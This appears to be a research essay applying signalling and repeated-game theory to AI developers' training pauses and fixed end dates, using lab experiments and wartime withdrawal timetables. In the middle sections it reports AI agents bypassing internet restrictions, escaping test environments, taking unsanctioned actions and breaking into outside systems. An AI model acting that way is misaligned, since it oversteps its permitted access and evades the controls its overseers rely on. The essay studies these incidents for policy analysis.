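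Some commenters suspected OpenAI of doing this. One commenter in the forum thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* thought the pause had nothing to do with safety and that the company wanted an excuse after disappointing its investors. Liu reports that others dismissed the pause as fashionable marketing. Outsiders can hardly check these guesses, or the suspicion that a training run had failed.

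States can often make their priorities clear when bargaining by admitting what they care about less. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable. A developer could similarly tell customers that it will accept a late launch but will not train without its new monitoring. A rival might believe this because the admission could lose the developer some customers. Altman instead said that new models were still coming soon.

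Yoder thinks reassurance can still work to some extent. He cites formal models in which states with compatible goals can signal this clearly enough to avoid all-out preventive war, though often not clearly enough to avoid harmful competition short of war. He also suggests that the receiver could hedge by opposing the sender to a limited degree whatever the sender does, which reduces what a hostile sender gains by pretending to be friendly. A competing AI developer might hedge by pausing only its riskiest training.

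### Promising not to use an advantage

Patell and Guest apply signalling theory to a more extreme case, in which the United States might acquire AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of other states. They ask how the United States could persuade those states not to attack first. They define restraint as a decision not to use such an advantage to threaten other states' survival. They set aside the option of not developing the technology, so a training pause is not restraint by their definition.

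In Fearon's games a defender signals that it will fight, whereas in Patell and Guest's model the sender signals that it will hold back. State A first learns whether it is restrained or aggressive, and chooses how costly a signal to send. State B sees the signal but not A's type, and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would harm both. If B does not, A obtains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. A gains nothing from exploiting it if restrained, but may gain a lot if aggressive. Exploitation by either type would harm B more than a war would.

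In this setting, a restrained state cannot prove its restraint by incurring a sunk cost. Suppose that each side would lose 5 in a war and that an aggressive A would gain 10 by exploiting its advantage. The aggressive A would accept a loss of up to 15 to prevent a war, since it would avoid losing 5 and then gain 10. A restrained A would accept a loss of only up to 5, so any loss large enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one. The dishonest type has more to gain from the signal here, whereas the honest type did in the earlier example of a developer pausing to prove its commitment to safety.

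Tying hands can work better. If A would lose at least 10 by breaking its promise, even an aggressive A would keep it, so B can rely on the promise even though it still cannot tell which type it faces.

Patell and Guest doubt that A could make the penalty large enough. A sum that seems huge today might be trivial to a state that AI had made vastly richer, and a state that dominated all others might care little what they thought of it. They call this the power-shift problem. There is also a type-shift problem, because a restrained government might change its mind or lose office. If B thinks this will happen with probability *p*, it should hold off only if

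*p* ≤ *c* / *V*

where *c* is what a preventive war would cost B and *V* is the harm B would suffer if A exploited its advantage. If these are 5 and 50, B will tolerate at most a 10% chance.

This condition matters only if the penalty would not stop an aggressive government. If the penalty for breaking the promise is larger than the gain from exploitation, a government that turns aggressive will still keep its word unless that gain has grown too. The two problems are therefore most serious together.

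Patell and Guest argue that restraint is more feasible when the adversary is uncertain. Using the same figures, suppose B sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible at all, a 60% chance that A will get it if so, and a 50% chance that A would then exploit it. The overall risk is 15%, so B attacks. If A's promises reduce the chance of exploitation to 30%, the overall risk falls to 9% and B holds off. If B were certain that A would get the advantage, A would have to reduce the chance of exploitation to 10%. Patell and Guest make this argument in words because their formal model assumes the advantage.

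### From states to companies

Companies cannot start preventive wars. A worried competitor will usually train faster instead, which is far less drastic and may even be profitable. This lowers *c* in the condition above, so the receiver tolerates less risk, and a rival company may be harder to reassure than a rival state. But companies can sign contracts that courts will enforce. Even a dominant company would need customers and have to obey a government, whereas a dominant state might answer to nobody.

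The power-shift and type-shift problems apply to companies, as does Patell and Guest's warning that some restraint measures could alert adversaries to the weapons they are meant to control. When OpenAI explained why it was delaying Astra, it also revealed how capable the model might be. A competitor could be reassured by the delay but still alarmed that OpenAI had built the model.

Foreign governments may see a company's pause differently than its competitors do. Patell and Guest point to US defence contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, as a sign that the US government wants these companies' technology. A foreign government can learn little from a training pause about how the US government would use existing models.

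### Resolve about safety and resolve about winning

A developer that gives up research time for safety work reveals how much it values safety relative to winning, but a rival cannot tell whether the developer cares a lot about safety or only a little about winning.

Suppose a developer's resolve on safety and its resolve to win are each equally likely to be high or low, and are unrelated. The developer always pauses if it cares more about safety than winning, never pauses if it cares more about winning, and pauses half the time if it cares about both equally.

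| Resolve about safety | Resolve about winning | Chance of pausing | Share of all pausing developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 100% | 50% |
| High | High | 50% | 25% |
| Low | Low | 50% | 25% |
| Low | High | 0% | 0% |

After a pause, the rival should raise its estimate that the developer is highly resolved about safety from 50% to 75%. It should also raise its estimate that the developer has low resolve about winning from 50% to 75%. One pause can therefore be evidence of both. But a quarter of the developers that pause are highly resolved about both safety and winning, and a rival that relaxed would misjudge them.

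Pachocki claims both kinds of resolve for OpenAI, saying it will hold back when necessary but also means to stay at the frontier. He could say this whether or not it was true, though some of the company's later conduct supports it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that in late September OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions. The company set no end date and said it would not resume training the model involved. But an incident had prompted the pause, as in the summer, which makes it weaker evidence of resolve. The training run also failed to stop automatically, and staff halted it about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. A rival might take that as a sign that OpenAI has little ability to control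 its models, whatever it thought about the company's resolve.

One objection is that rivals care only about a developer's resolve to win. A competitor planning its next release needs to know how long OpenAI will be slow, and OpenAI's reasons for slowing down don't affect the competitor's market share. The objection is reasonable if the competitor believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma and is safe from whatever went wrong at OpenAI.

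Competitors had little reason to feel safe in August. Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), and the UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. ARY News reports that three Anthropic models had broken into three organisations' systems.

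If an accident at one company would hurt both, a rival may prefer pausing together to training alone. Suppose each developer that trains has a 10% chance of causing an accident that lowers both companies' payoffs by 15. In the prisoner's dilemma above, training alone is then worth 5 − 1.5, or 3.5, less than the 4 from pausing together. The rival now has stag hunt preferences and will match a pause that it trusts enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption about states, treating loss of control over a superintelligent system as harmful to both the developer and its rival.

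A rival that fears the same accident therefore cares about both kinds of resolve. It wants to know whether the developer is committed enough to safety to keep the pause. It also wants to know how determined the developer is to win, because that affects what the rival can learn about the danger from the pause. If a developer that badly wants to win stops anyway, the danger is probably serious, whereas a pause by one that never cared much about winning is weaker evidence.

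Fear of the same accident gives a competitor less reason to pause when each company would bear only its own losses, because the competitor can repair its own controls and keep training. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose between safe and unsafe development, and choosing unsafe development builds up that player's own risk of disaster. Each player can expect 59 points if both always choose safety, and 68 points multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster if neither ever does. Both are therefore better off choosing safety only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

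Anthropic seems to have worried mainly about its own accidents. After several incidents, it suspended some hacking tests and high-risk training environments, then later resumed most of its training, according to Report's *Axios* (2026), a Russian-language summary of Axios' reporting. Fortune reports that Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, months before OpenAI's pause. The company evidently took the danger seriously but still maintained that good safeguards would make a pause on its most capable models unnecessary.

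## What does a fixed end date do to a rival's incentives?

A competitor deciding whether to match a pause will want to know how long the pause will last. A developer that names an end date limits how much it can lose by keeping its promise, and tells the competitor how long it would have to wait. On that date, everyone can also see whether the developer restarts as promised or asks for more time.

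A fixed end date limits how much a pause can harm a developer, which makes the promise to pause easier to keep. Suppose a pause does a developer 3 units of harm a month. A two-month pause then does 6 units of harm in total, and halfway through, the developer could avoid only 3 by restarting early. Three months into an open-ended pause, the developer may still expect heavy losses, so the temptation to restart won't necessarily shrink.

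A promise that is easy to keep is weak evidence of commitment, though. In the earlier example of a developer pausing to prove its commitment to safety, the pause separated committed developers from uncommitted ones only if the loss from it was between 10 and 16. A four-month pause, with a loss of 12, is long enough, but a two-month pause is too short. A developer that chooses a very early end date to be sure of keeping its promise may therefore not convince anyone that it is committed.

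Knowing the date helps a rival that can gain by waiting. Critics of announced withdrawal dates in wars fear that the enemy will lie low until the date passes and then act. A rival AI developer seldom needs to lie low, because it can keep training while the other is paused. But it may gain by waiting if the paused developer wants something from it, such as agreement to common safety rules. *False Negotiations* describes parties that negotiate with no intention of agreeing. They stall until some outside change improves their position, but keep talking because walking out could endanger it. A rival that disliked the proposed rules could do the same until the pause ended.

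Anyone can check a fixed end date, unlike a promise to pause "until it is safe", but outsiders may take weeks to discover that a developer secretly resumed training early. Keeping to the date also doesn't show that the developer has fixed the problem. If repairs take longer than expected, the developer has to either extend the pause, which may look like a sign of trouble, or restart with the problem unsolved.

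### A joint pause with a known last month

Suppose two developers agree to pause for four months, and each decides every month whether to pause or train. The monthly payoffs are the same as in the previous section's prisoner's dilemma. Each developer gets 4 if both pause and 2 if both train. If only one trains, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

In the fourth and last month, each developer does better by training, whatever the other does, and neither can retaliate later. Both therefore train. In the third month both can foresee this, so they know that pausing won't bring cooperation in the fourth, and they train then too. The same reasoning applies to the second month and the first, so the agreement fails from the start. Game theorists call this backward induction. It gives the same result however many months the agreement covers, provided that both developers know which month is the last and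 each knows that the other will reason this way.

If nobody knows which month is the last, backward induction has no starting point. Let δ be the chance that the game continues for another month, and suppose each developer pauses until the other trains, then trains for good. A developer that keeps pausing gets 4 a month, while one that breaks the agreement gets 5 once and 2 a month afterwards. Pausing is at least as good when

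4 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 2δ / (1 − δ)

which is true if δ is at least one third. The joint pause can therefore survive even if it is more likely than not to end each month, but it cannot survive a last month that both sides know for certain.

### Why cooperation can survive a known ending

In experiments, people usually cooperate for a while even when they know which round is the last, contrary to what backward induction predicts. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that selfish, rational players might do this if they were slightly unsure of each other.

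The main model in "Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma" has one player who thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move. This doubt gives the other player a reason to act like a tit-for-tat player even if it is selfish. Defecting would reveal that it is selfish, and both sides would then defect for the rest of the game. As long as it cooperates, its opponent stays unsure and has reason to go on cooperating.

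The argument is easiest to follow if we rescale the payoffs so that both sides training is worth 0 and both pausing is worth 1. Training alone is then worth *a* = 1.5 and pausing alone *b* = −1. Let *q* be the probability that the opponent assigns to tit for tat, and *n* the number of rounds left. A selfish player that defects gets at most *a* now and nothing later. If it cooperates, it gets at least *b* now and at least *q*(*n* − 2) + 3*b* − *a* later. Cooperation is therefore certain to be better if

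*n* > (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*q*) / *q*

The selfish player copies tit for tat as long as more than 16 rounds remain if *q* is 50%, or more than 72 if *q* is 10%. These thresholds don't depend on the game's total length, so a longer game adds cooperative rounds at the beginning without lengthening the uncooperative stretch at the end.

The formula guarantees nothing for developers who plan a four-month pause and review it monthly, because four rounds are too few. But the formula is very cautious. Kreps and colleagues point out that, with these same payoffs, their method allows for defection in the last ten rounds even when the opponent is certain to face tit for tat, although defection should then occur only in the last round.

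Doubt about the end date can also support cooperation. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible with even a tiny departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds. Common knowledge requires everyone to know the number, know that the others know it, and so on. Two companies that have both read the same end date may lack it if one suspects that the other expects an extension. A developer that often extends its pauses might therefore find a joint pause easier to sustain, even though rivals would trust its dates less.

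In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model in an experiment and concluded that it predicted behaviour well.

### Known and uncertain endings in the laboratory

The cleanest comparison is in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005). Dal Bó had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles play prisoner's dilemmas for money. In half the sessions, they knew the number of rounds. In the other half, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. A game with a three-quarters chance of continuing lasts four rounds on average, so Dal Bó compared it with a game of exactly four. No two students met in more than one game, so they couldn't carry grudges or goodwill into the next.

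The table shows how often students cooperated, leaving out the first three games of each kind, when they were still learning.

| Round | Exactly four rounds | Four rounds on average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 34.6% | 46.2% |
| Second | 21.6% | 40.8% |
| Third | 19.0% | 38.8% |
| Fourth | 10.6% | 34.6% |

In the known last round, students cooperated about as rarely as in one-round games. They also cooperated less from the start, apparently because they foresaw how the game would end. Dal Bó separately checked whether students overestimated the length of the random games, which would have given them an extra reason to cooperate, and found that 93% of estimates were correct or too low.

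Students defected more often than not in both kinds of game, so an uncertain ending did not guarantee cooperation. Cooperation also depended on the payoffs. Dal Bó used two payoff tables, and the calculation above shows that cooperation can last if the chance of continuing is at least 45% with the first table and 54% with the second. When he set the chance at 50%, both players cooperated in 19% of rounds with the first table and 3% with the second.

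*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) examines how a known ending affects people over time. Students at New York University played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds, and always knew which. Some had an "easy" payoff table and others a "difficult" one, in which a player gained more by exploiting a partner and lost more by being exploited. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90%. It stayed mostly between 40% and 60% in the easy four-round and difficult eight-round games, and declined in the difficult four-round game.

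Embrey and colleagues explain these results by how much trust cooperation required. They consider a player who expects the other either to always defect or to cooperate until someone defects, and calculate how likely the second must be for the player to benefit from cooperating in the same way. By their formula, this minimum probability is 19% in the easy eight-round game, 85% in the difficult four-round game and roughly 40% in the other two. A longer game increases the reward for mutual cooperation, but a player who wrongly trusts the other still loses out in only one round.

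With four months left in the joint pause above, the formula requires a developer to be 29% confident that its rival will reciprocate. The required confidence rises to 40% with three months left and 67% with two. In the last month, no amount of confidence is enough. If the pause instead has an uncertain ending that is always four months away on average, the figure stays at 29%. On this measure, the fixed date therefore does no harm at first and most of its harm near the end.

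The calculation ignores the option of cooperating for a while and then defecting, which the students gradually learned to take. The best response to someone who will defect in round five is to defect in round four, so cooperation broke down earlier as the students gained experience, though the change was slow. In the eight-round games, cooperation generally lasted six rounds at first and still lasted four or five by the end of the session. AI developers will not get to practise thirty times, which suggests that a first joint pause with an end date would fail late if it failed at all. But rivals may well anticipate a late breakdown. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their opponents to do. The players' forecasts were generally accurate, and they expected behaviour to develop differently when the length was fixed.

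A known ending reduces cooperation much less if each side can respond quickly. In *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012), Friedman and Oprea had people play 60-second prisoner's dilemmas. When players could change their choice at any moment, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions. When the researchers divided the game into eight turns, the rate was less than half as high. If a player can retaliate within a second, the other gains almost nothing by defecting first.

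An AI developer's response time depends largely on the detection lag, the time it takes to discover that a rival has broken its promise. If a company needs three weeks to discover that its rival has resumed training, a four-week joint pause is close to a game with a single round. The same lag matters far less in a year-long pause.

The laboratory games also differ from a pause because they stop after the last round, whereas AI developers go on competing when a pause ends. A developer that broke a joint pause in its final week might find nobody willing to join the next one. The argument from backward induction is therefore weaker for a pause than for the whole competition, unless a developer expects to win outright soon after the end date. For example, a company that thought recursive self-improvement was about to give it an unassailable lead would have little reason to care whether others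 would cooperate with it later.

### When it helps to reveal a deadline

Negotiators who revealed their deadlines did better than those who kept them secret, according to BizTimes' *Negotiations*. Yet negotiators worry that a date will make them look weak, and many learn never to disclose one. Moore (2004) challenged this advice with experiments in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*. Even experienced negotiators predicted that a deadline known to both sides would hurt them by forcing them to concede too early, according to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Famous Negotiations Cases*.

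According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation, two sides are more likely to settle before time runs out when both know it is short, and an opponent who knows about the deadline concedes sooner because stalling will bring no further advantage. Negotiators who expected to suffer were thinking of the pressure on themselves and overlooking the equal pressure on the other side. If they had kept the deadline secret, only they would have been in a hurry.

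After months of deadlock in their 1998–99 dispute with the players, the National Basketball Association's owners announced that they would cancel the rest of the season unless the two sides reached agreement by 7 January. The players settled on 6 January, on terms that strongly favoured the owners. The date had little significance, and the deadline would have been useless if the players had expected talks to continue past it. The owners may also have been better able to afford a lost season, so the deadline probably does not fully explain the outcome.

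Moore's result depends on the deadline ending the bargaining for both sides. Esade's *Tik tok tactics* distinguishes final deadlines, which hurt everyone if there is no agreement, from losses that build up over time, which can fall on one side alone. A unilateral pause mostly causes the second kind of loss, since the paused developer loses progress every week and its rival does not. When the pause ends, the developer resumes training and the rival carries on as before. The rival loses nothing at that point by having refused to agree, so it has no reason to concede beforehand.

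A developer could create a genuine deadline by arranging for something both sides value to expire, so that the rival would lose by waiting. It might offer to share its new monitoring methods with any competitor that accepts common rules before the pause ends. A government could create a similar deadline by promising to impose its own rules if the companies had not agreed by then.

Even a genuine deadline would be least useful against a competitor set on racing. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), which pooled earlier research, concludes that time pressure makes concessions and agreement more likely, but less so when the opponent is inflexible and negotiates aggressively.

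Disclosure may also work for the weaker party. *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* describes an experiment in which negotiators gained by revealing their deadlines, however poor their alternatives to a deal were. This finding needs more support before anyone relies on it, because Moore has recorded that his co-author Francesca Gino collected and analysed the data for their closely related paper, *Why Negotiators Should Reveal Their Deadlines* (2008), and there are serious questions about the data in some of Gino's other work.

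### What a pause does to a lead

A rival that does not want an agreement will simply ask how much ground it can make up. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and stops training for two. If the follower keeps its full pace, the lead falls to four months. If half of the follower's progress depends on copying the leader's new work, the follower advances by only one month during the pause, and the lead falls to five. In general,

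new lead = old lead − length of pause × (1 − share of progress that depends on copying)

At full pace the follower would draw level after six months, and at half pace after twelve.

The half-pace figure probably understates how much of its lead the leader would lose. A follower that is six months behind may still have six months of the leader's published work to learn from, so it slows down immediately only if it relies on new releases. The follower could also speed up by renting more computing capacity or moving staff from other projects. If it doubled its full pace, a two-month pause would cut the lead from six months to two.

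A limit on release alone could have the opposite effect. If the leader withholds its new model but keeps training, it advances by two months while a follower that depends on copying for half its progress advances by one, so the lead grows by a month, to seven months.

If the follower knows the end date, it can work out whether a sprint is worth the money. Suppose doubling its pace costs the follower 10 upfront, and catching up before the leader restarts is worth 50. At double pace, it needs three months to close a six-month gap. The open-ended pauses in the table last at least one month and then have the same chance of ending each month.

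| Leader's pause | Chance that the follower draws level | Follower's average gain from sprinting |
|---|---|---|
| Two months, fixed | 0% | −10 |
| Open-ended, two months on average | 25% | 2.5 |
| Four months, fixed | 100% | 40 |
| Open-ended, four months on average | 56% | 18 |

A fixed end date protects the leader during the short pause because the follower can see that it will not catch up in time. An open-ended pause of the same average length would tempt the follower to try. With the longer pause, a fixed date helps the follower, which can then be certain of catching up in time instead of gambling that the pause will last long enough.

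An open-ended pause also becomes more tempting to a follower the longer it continues. A follower might at first think the two open-ended pauses in the table equally likely. If the leader is still paused in the third month, that follower would put the chance that it faces the longer kind at 69%. The leader has some protection if its stated condition is loose enough to let it restart when it sees the follower closing in. A leader that has named a date can restart early only by breaking its promise.

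An end date for a pause looks credible when it comes too soon for the rival to catch up but late enough that the pause is a real sacrifice. The developer can then keep its word without losing its lead, and rivals can use the announced date to confirm that it has. A developer with a small lead may have no such date, because any pause long enough to be convincing would also let the follower overtake it. If it announces a date anyway, it removes the follower's main risk in rushing to catch up, which is that the leader will restart too soon.

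## Do opponents in war wait out an announced withdrawal date?

The fear that an opponent will wait out an announced date comes mainly from wars in which a foreign army says when it will leave. The most detailed evidence comes from Afghanistan. Between 2011 and 2014, a NATO-led coalition handed responsibility for security to Afghan forces, one group of districts at a time, and then sent most of its troops home. *Security Transitions* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2021) examined how violence changed at each step.

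The study uses declassified military records of more than 200,000 insurgent attacks from 2008 to 2014. It also uses quarterly surveys on local security, which ran until 2016 and covered about 370,000 Afghans in total. The surveys are a useful check because the coalition may have recorded attacks less reliably as its troops left.

### Violence fell, then rose

In March 2011, President Hamid Karzai announced the first group of districts to be handed over, and four more groups followed. This let Fetzer and colleagues compare districts that had just been handed over with others in the same region where foreign troops were still in charge. Anything that affected the whole region, such as the weather or an order from Taliban leaders, should have affected both sets of districts. This difference-in-differences design assumes that violence would have changed in the same way in both sets without a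 handover, which is plausible here because the trends beforehand were similar.

After Afghan forces took charge, attacks that caused casualties fell by about 0.12 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much violence typically varied between districts and over time.) Close-range attacks fell by about 0.10 and roadside bombs by about 0.075. These changes are small, but in the surveys, the share of people who said that security had improved also rose by about 3 percentage points.

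The second step, in which the coalition closed its bases, is harder to study because commanders could largely choose which bases to close first. If they began with places they expected to stay calm, the closures would look harmless even if they caused violence elsewhere. A simple comparison indeed finds no link between closures and violence.

Fetzer and colleagues avoided this problem by using the logistics of the withdrawal. Only ten airports could handle the heavy transport planes needed to carry equipment out of the country, so the coalition tended to empty remote bases first and move everything inwards. The researchers used each district's distance from these airports to predict when its bases would close, and tested whether violence rose at the predicted times. They estimated that closures increased violence by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, which more than cancelled out the earlier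 fall and left a net rise of about 0.3. The share of people reporting better security dropped by about 18 percentage points.

The result assumes that after 2011 distance from these airports affected violence only through the timing of closures, which nobody can fully test. The researchers allowed for some other possibilities, such as the Taliban moving from remote areas towards towns. Their estimates are also imprecise. For attacks with casualties, the 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 1.1 standard deviations. The surveys can't settle the matter because the relevant part of the survey analysis relies on the same assumption.

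National figures suggest that the rise was real. *Withdrawal Deadlines in War* (Miller, 2020), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, cites estimates that violence increased by 15 to 20% in 2013. Civilian deaths reached a record in 2014.

### Were the Taliban lying low?

Fetzer and colleagues think the Taliban held back during the handover so that foreign troops would leave. They model this as a signalling game with two periods. NATO doesn't know whether the local Taliban are strong or weak compared with the Afghan forces. In the first period, NATO stands back and watches whether the Taliban attack. It then decides whether to stay, and the Taliban choose again whether to attack. A Taliban group gains by attacking only if it is strong and NATO has not decided to stay.

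Suppose, with invented numbers, that NATO thinks there is a 30% chance that the Taliban are strong. NATO would lose 0.5 by staying, and 1 if the Taliban attacked after it left. If the Taliban attack during the handover, NATO learns that they are strong and stays, because 0.5 is less than 1. If they don't attack, NATO learns nothing, since a weak group wouldn't have attacked either. Its expected loss from leaving is then only 0.3, so it leaves.

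A strong group that attacks at once gains 1 but then faces NATO in the second period. If it waits, it gives up that 1 but can attack freely later, which the model assumes is worth more. Waiting works as long as NATO's cost of staying is between 0.3 and 1. Below 0.3, NATO would stay even in quiet districts, and above 1, it would leave whatever happened.

American officials treated the calm as good news. In July 2013 the Defense Department reported that Afghan forces had performed effectively and lost no major bases or district centres.

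In this model, NATO leaves only if a condition is met, and the Taliban keep quiet to meet it. If NATO had been certain to leave on a fixed date, calm could not have influenced its decision, although the Taliban might still have saved their fighters for later. In practice, NATO said the handover would depend on conditions in each district, but it had also committed to finishing by the end of 2014, and political leaders repeatedly called the process "irreversible". Fetzer and colleagues accept that the Taliban may simply have wanted to let the troops leave faster, whatever NATO believed about the Taliban's strength.

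The Afghan evidence therefore raises as much doubt about condition-based limits as about date-based ones. An opponent can wait for a date to pass. It can also behave well just long enough to meet a condition that depends on its own behaviour.

Violence may instead have fallen at the handover because Afghan forces were better than foreigners at working with local people, or because the Taliban found it harder to recruit fighters once the targets were fellow Afghans. But neither possibility explains why violence rose after the bases closed.

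A more serious alternative explanation is that Afghan troops did well only while they had foreign support. Fetzer and colleagues found no signs of this during the handover. People did not report less misbehaviour by Afghan soldiers or become more confident that the army would defeat the insurgents. Foreign forces were no more likely than before to respond to attacks with air support or medical evacuation.

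These tests weaken the alternative explanation but don't rule it out. After bases closed, people were about 10 points more likely to say that the Afghan army needed full international support. Weaker defences would have led to more successful attacks even if the Taliban had never held back. The claim that the Taliban lay low is needed mainly to explain the earlier fall in violence, which was smaller than the later rise.

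Fetzer and colleagues see the same pattern in two other withdrawals. In 1988 the Soviet Union published a timetable for leaving Afghanistan, and insurgent attacks declined during a temporary ceasefire, which the insurgents abandoned once Soviet troops had gone. Most of these insurgents had no connection with the later Taliban, so the pattern was not the result of one organisation reusing its own tactic.

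The other case, the American withdrawal from Iraq in 2011, fits less well. Miller notes that violence dropped steeply in 2007 and 2008, after the United States had sent extra troops, and stayed low until the last American troops left. Much of the decline therefore came before the American and Iraqi governments agreed on a withdrawal date in November 2008.

### Doubts are different from dates

Politicians who question a war in public are often accused of encouraging the enemy, but a withdrawal date creates a different incentive. While a government is undecided, insurgents may attack more in the hope of pushing it to leave. Once it has agreed to leave, further attacks might only persuade it to stay.

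Iyengar and Monten (2008), in *Is There an "Emboldenment" Effect?*, contrast these two strategies and call the second "playing dead". They give a reason why insurgents in Iraq might not lie low until the Americans left. Insurgents need the support of civilians who have not yet chosen a side, and a group that disappears from view may lose that support.

To test whether public doubts led to more attacks, they compared Iraqi provinces where many people had satellite television, and so could follow American news, with provinces where few did. They picked out weeks when the American media carried at least ten mentions of senior officials saying that critics of the war were encouraging extremists. Among eight provinces with similar social and economic conditions, attacks after such weeks rose 7 to 10% more in those where satellite television was common. The difference disappeared after about two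 weeks, which suggests that insurgents may only have brought forward attacks they were already planning. Insurgents also shifted their attacks from civilians to American troops, so more soldiers died but fewer people died overall.

The timing fits the idea that insurgents respond while a decision is still open. Iyengar and Monten found no significant effect in the year after President George W. Bush's 2004 re-election, when American policy seemed settled. The effect appeared as the 2006 congressional elections approached and withdrawal became more likely.

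Officials may have complained about critics more often when the fighting was bad, so Iyengar and Monten repeated the test using the release dates of opinion polls, which were unlikely to depend on that week's violence. They got similar results. But their estimates varied considerably with the method, and they left out Baghdad, where about 35% of the violence took place, because it was so unlike the rest of the country. They advise caution about the size of the effect.

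More than a decade later, the same two researchers tested the claim again and found no increase in attacks on either soldiers or civilians. This time they compared districts and months rather than provinces and weeks. They measured debate by counting news articles about withdrawal, and took their records of attacks from a research project at Princeton University. The result was the same whether or not they included Baghdad.

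The new test could easily have missed an effect as small as the original one. For attacks on troops, it could reliably detect only differences of about 22% or more with Baghdad excluded, or 28% or more with it included. A rise of 7 to 10% that lasted two weeks would be even harder to detect in monthly figures. The second study is good evidence against a large effect of public doubt, but a small, brief effect remains possible.

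### A secret timetable and two public ones

American presidents have disagreed about whether to publish their withdrawal plans. In November 1969 Richard Nixon told the public that he had a timetable for leaving Vietnam but would not reveal it. By 1971 he privately aimed to have the troops out by the November 1972 presidential election. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later explained that a public date would have removed North Vietnam's last reasons to negotiate, and that "it would then simply outwait us".

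Miller compares this with the public timetables in Iraq and Afghanistan.

| War | Timetable | During the withdrawal | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Secret, aimed at the election of November 1972 | North Vietnam launched a major offensive in spring 1972 | North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975 |
| Iraq | Public from November 2008, with all troops out by the end of 2011 | Attacks stayed low | Islamic State captured Mosul in 2014 and American forces returned |
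| Afghanistan | Public from December 2009, with further dates added later | Attacks were still declining in 2012, after the United States had sent extra troops | The Taliban briefly took the city of Kunduz in 2015 and President Obama cancelled the full withdrawal |

Secrecy helped Nixon little because he could not hide the withdrawal itself. He announced nine troop reductions in 1971 and 1972, and a force that had once numbered about 545,000 shrank to about 16,000 advisers. Kissinger had warned him in September 1969 that if troops left too quickly, the enemy might decide it only had to wait.

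North Vietnam did not wait for American forces to finish withdrawing before it launched an offensive in 1972. South Vietnamese forces stopped the offensive with the help of American air power, and the North then dropped its demand that the South's president be removed. A second offensive succeeded in 1975, when that air power was gone. North Vietnam would probably have done better to wait the first time, but it evidently did not think so.

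It is unclear how firmly anyone in Iraq believed in the withdrawal date. Many American officers expected the two governments to agree at the last minute that some troops would stay. Talks to arrange this failed in 2011, partly because Iraq would not grant American soldiers immunity from prosecution. Some people did expect the insurgents to wait. In March 2009 Iraq's prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, warned American officers that al-Qaeda would use the drawdown to rebuild.

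Obama also knew the risk when he announced a date for Afghanistan. He said that a timetable might encourage the enemy to "run out the clock", but judged that Americans needed to see an end to the war. The share of Americans who called the war a mistake still rose, from 36% in November 2009 to 49% in February 2014. Miller suggests that voters may have taken the deadline as a sign that their leaders had lost faith in the war. If so, an announcement meant to preserve support at home made leaders seem to have little resolve to keep fighting.

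Miller concludes that withdrawal timetables almost certainly made the outcomes of all three wars worse. His cases are better evidence against leaving early than against announcing a date. A withdrawing army takes its aircraft, trainers and intelligence with it, and that loss alone could explain much of what followed. Vietnam ended at least as badly as the other two wars even though its timetable was secret.

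Leaders also tend to set dates when a war is going badly. Miller himself describes timetables as a way of accepting defeat gracefully, so a date may be a symptom of failure as well as a cause. A fairer test would include similar wars in which the foreign army left without a timetable, and he has none. The Afghan study's comparison between districts deals with some of these problems, but all the districts faced the same national deadline, so it can't show what the Taliban would have done without one.

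### Did deadlines make allies do more?

The main military argument for a deadline is that it forces an ally to take over. American commanders in Vietnam wrote in 1969 that troop reductions were necessary for "compelling the South Vietnamese to take over the war". Obama made the same argument about Afghanistan, saying that without a timeframe there would be no urgency in working with its government. Robert Gates, his defence secretary, first wanted a more flexible withdrawal but came to think only something dramatic would make Afghan leaders accept responsibility for their own security.

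Miller finds little sign that this worked. Iraq's security forces grew by about 500,000 people between 2003 and 2008, but by fewer than 100,000 in the three years of the withdrawal, though growth might have slowed anyway given their size. It is more telling that in September 2010 they could not supply their own units in the field or defend their airspace, and still could not when the Americans left. The deadline was partly responsible, because American staff who might have been training Iraqis were busy organising the departure.

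The evidence from Afghanistan is slightly more favorable to the deadline. Afghan security forces grew from 195,000 to 323,000 in the two years after Obama's announcement. But Obama also sent 30,000 extra American troops, and Miller attributes the growth to them. The deadline was meant to speed up reforms too, but the World Bank's indicators showed no significant progress on political stability or the rule of law.

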